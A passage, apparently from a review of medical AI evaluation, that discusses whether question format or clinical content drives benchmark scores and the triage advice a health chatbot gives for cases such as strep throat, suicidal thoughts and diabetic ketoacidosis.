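A model might know the medicine but struggle with an unusual question format. If so, its accuracy should fall whenever the format changes, practice with the format should help, and people should have similar trouble.

"None of the above" fits this explanation best. Students do worse when it is the right answer, and training a small model on such questions made it choose the option more readily. People avoid it outside medicine too. In *Analyzing Repetition and Interference Effects in Memory-Constrained User Simulators* (2026), 201 people answered questions about short passages they heard. They scored 35% when "None of the above" was right and 67% on other questions with a single right answer, though the content of the questions may also have differed in difficulty.

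Other format changes, such as Roman numerals and missing labels, lowered the strongest models' scores only slightly in ReMedQA, so an unfamiliar appearance isn't enough to cause a large fall. The format has to change the task, for example by requiring the model to reject every option or to answer without being given any.

Nananukul and Kejriwal interpret the 31-point fall without options as a sign that much of a multiple-choice score reflects skill at using the options rather than medical knowledge. They are probably right to some extent, but part of the fall was unavoidable. One question asks for "the true statement" about a type of baby tooth, which nobody can answer without seeing the statements.

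The models may also have reasoned less when they had no options. They used an average of about 2,200 tokens per question with the options and 700 without. The largest drop was for Qwen3.5-9B, which went from about 5,700 tokens to 500 and lost 36.8 points. The researchers describe the settings as otherwise identical, but their token counts combine the prompt and the answer. Giving the models the same amount of reasoning in both settings would show how much of the fall in scores comes from the missing options.

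### Surface features and clinical content

If changing only the wording of a question changes the model's answer, the answer depends on wording. This doesn't show that the model ignores the medical facts, because they were the same in both versions. To test whether a model uses the facts, researchers have to change them and keep the wording as similar as possible.

Suppose a model advises a visit for 90% of neatly written messages about crushing chest pain and 10% of those about a paper cut. If typos lower the chest pain figure to 85%, the advice depends on spelling, but far more on the complaint. A model that ignored clinical content would advise a visit equally often for both complaints.

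ChatGPT Health used clinical content. Adding test results, vital signs and examination findings raised its accuracy on the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%. For a patient with a sore throat and a mild fever, it recommended staying at home in all 16 versions when the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. Without the results, it recommended seeing a doctor in 13 of 16. It also never recommended too little urgency in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

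But the same tool also reacted to test results that should not have mattered. For a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood tests, which don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Ramaswamy and colleagues found the opposite pattern in another patient with suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in 16 of 16 responses with test results and 7 of 16 without.

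In other cases the tool used relevant findings but gave them the wrong weight. It recommended the emergency department for a man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms. When the message also included blood tests that confirmed the emergency, it recommended the emergency department in 11 of 16 versions. In some of its explanations, it described his normal potassium and creatinine levels as reassuring.
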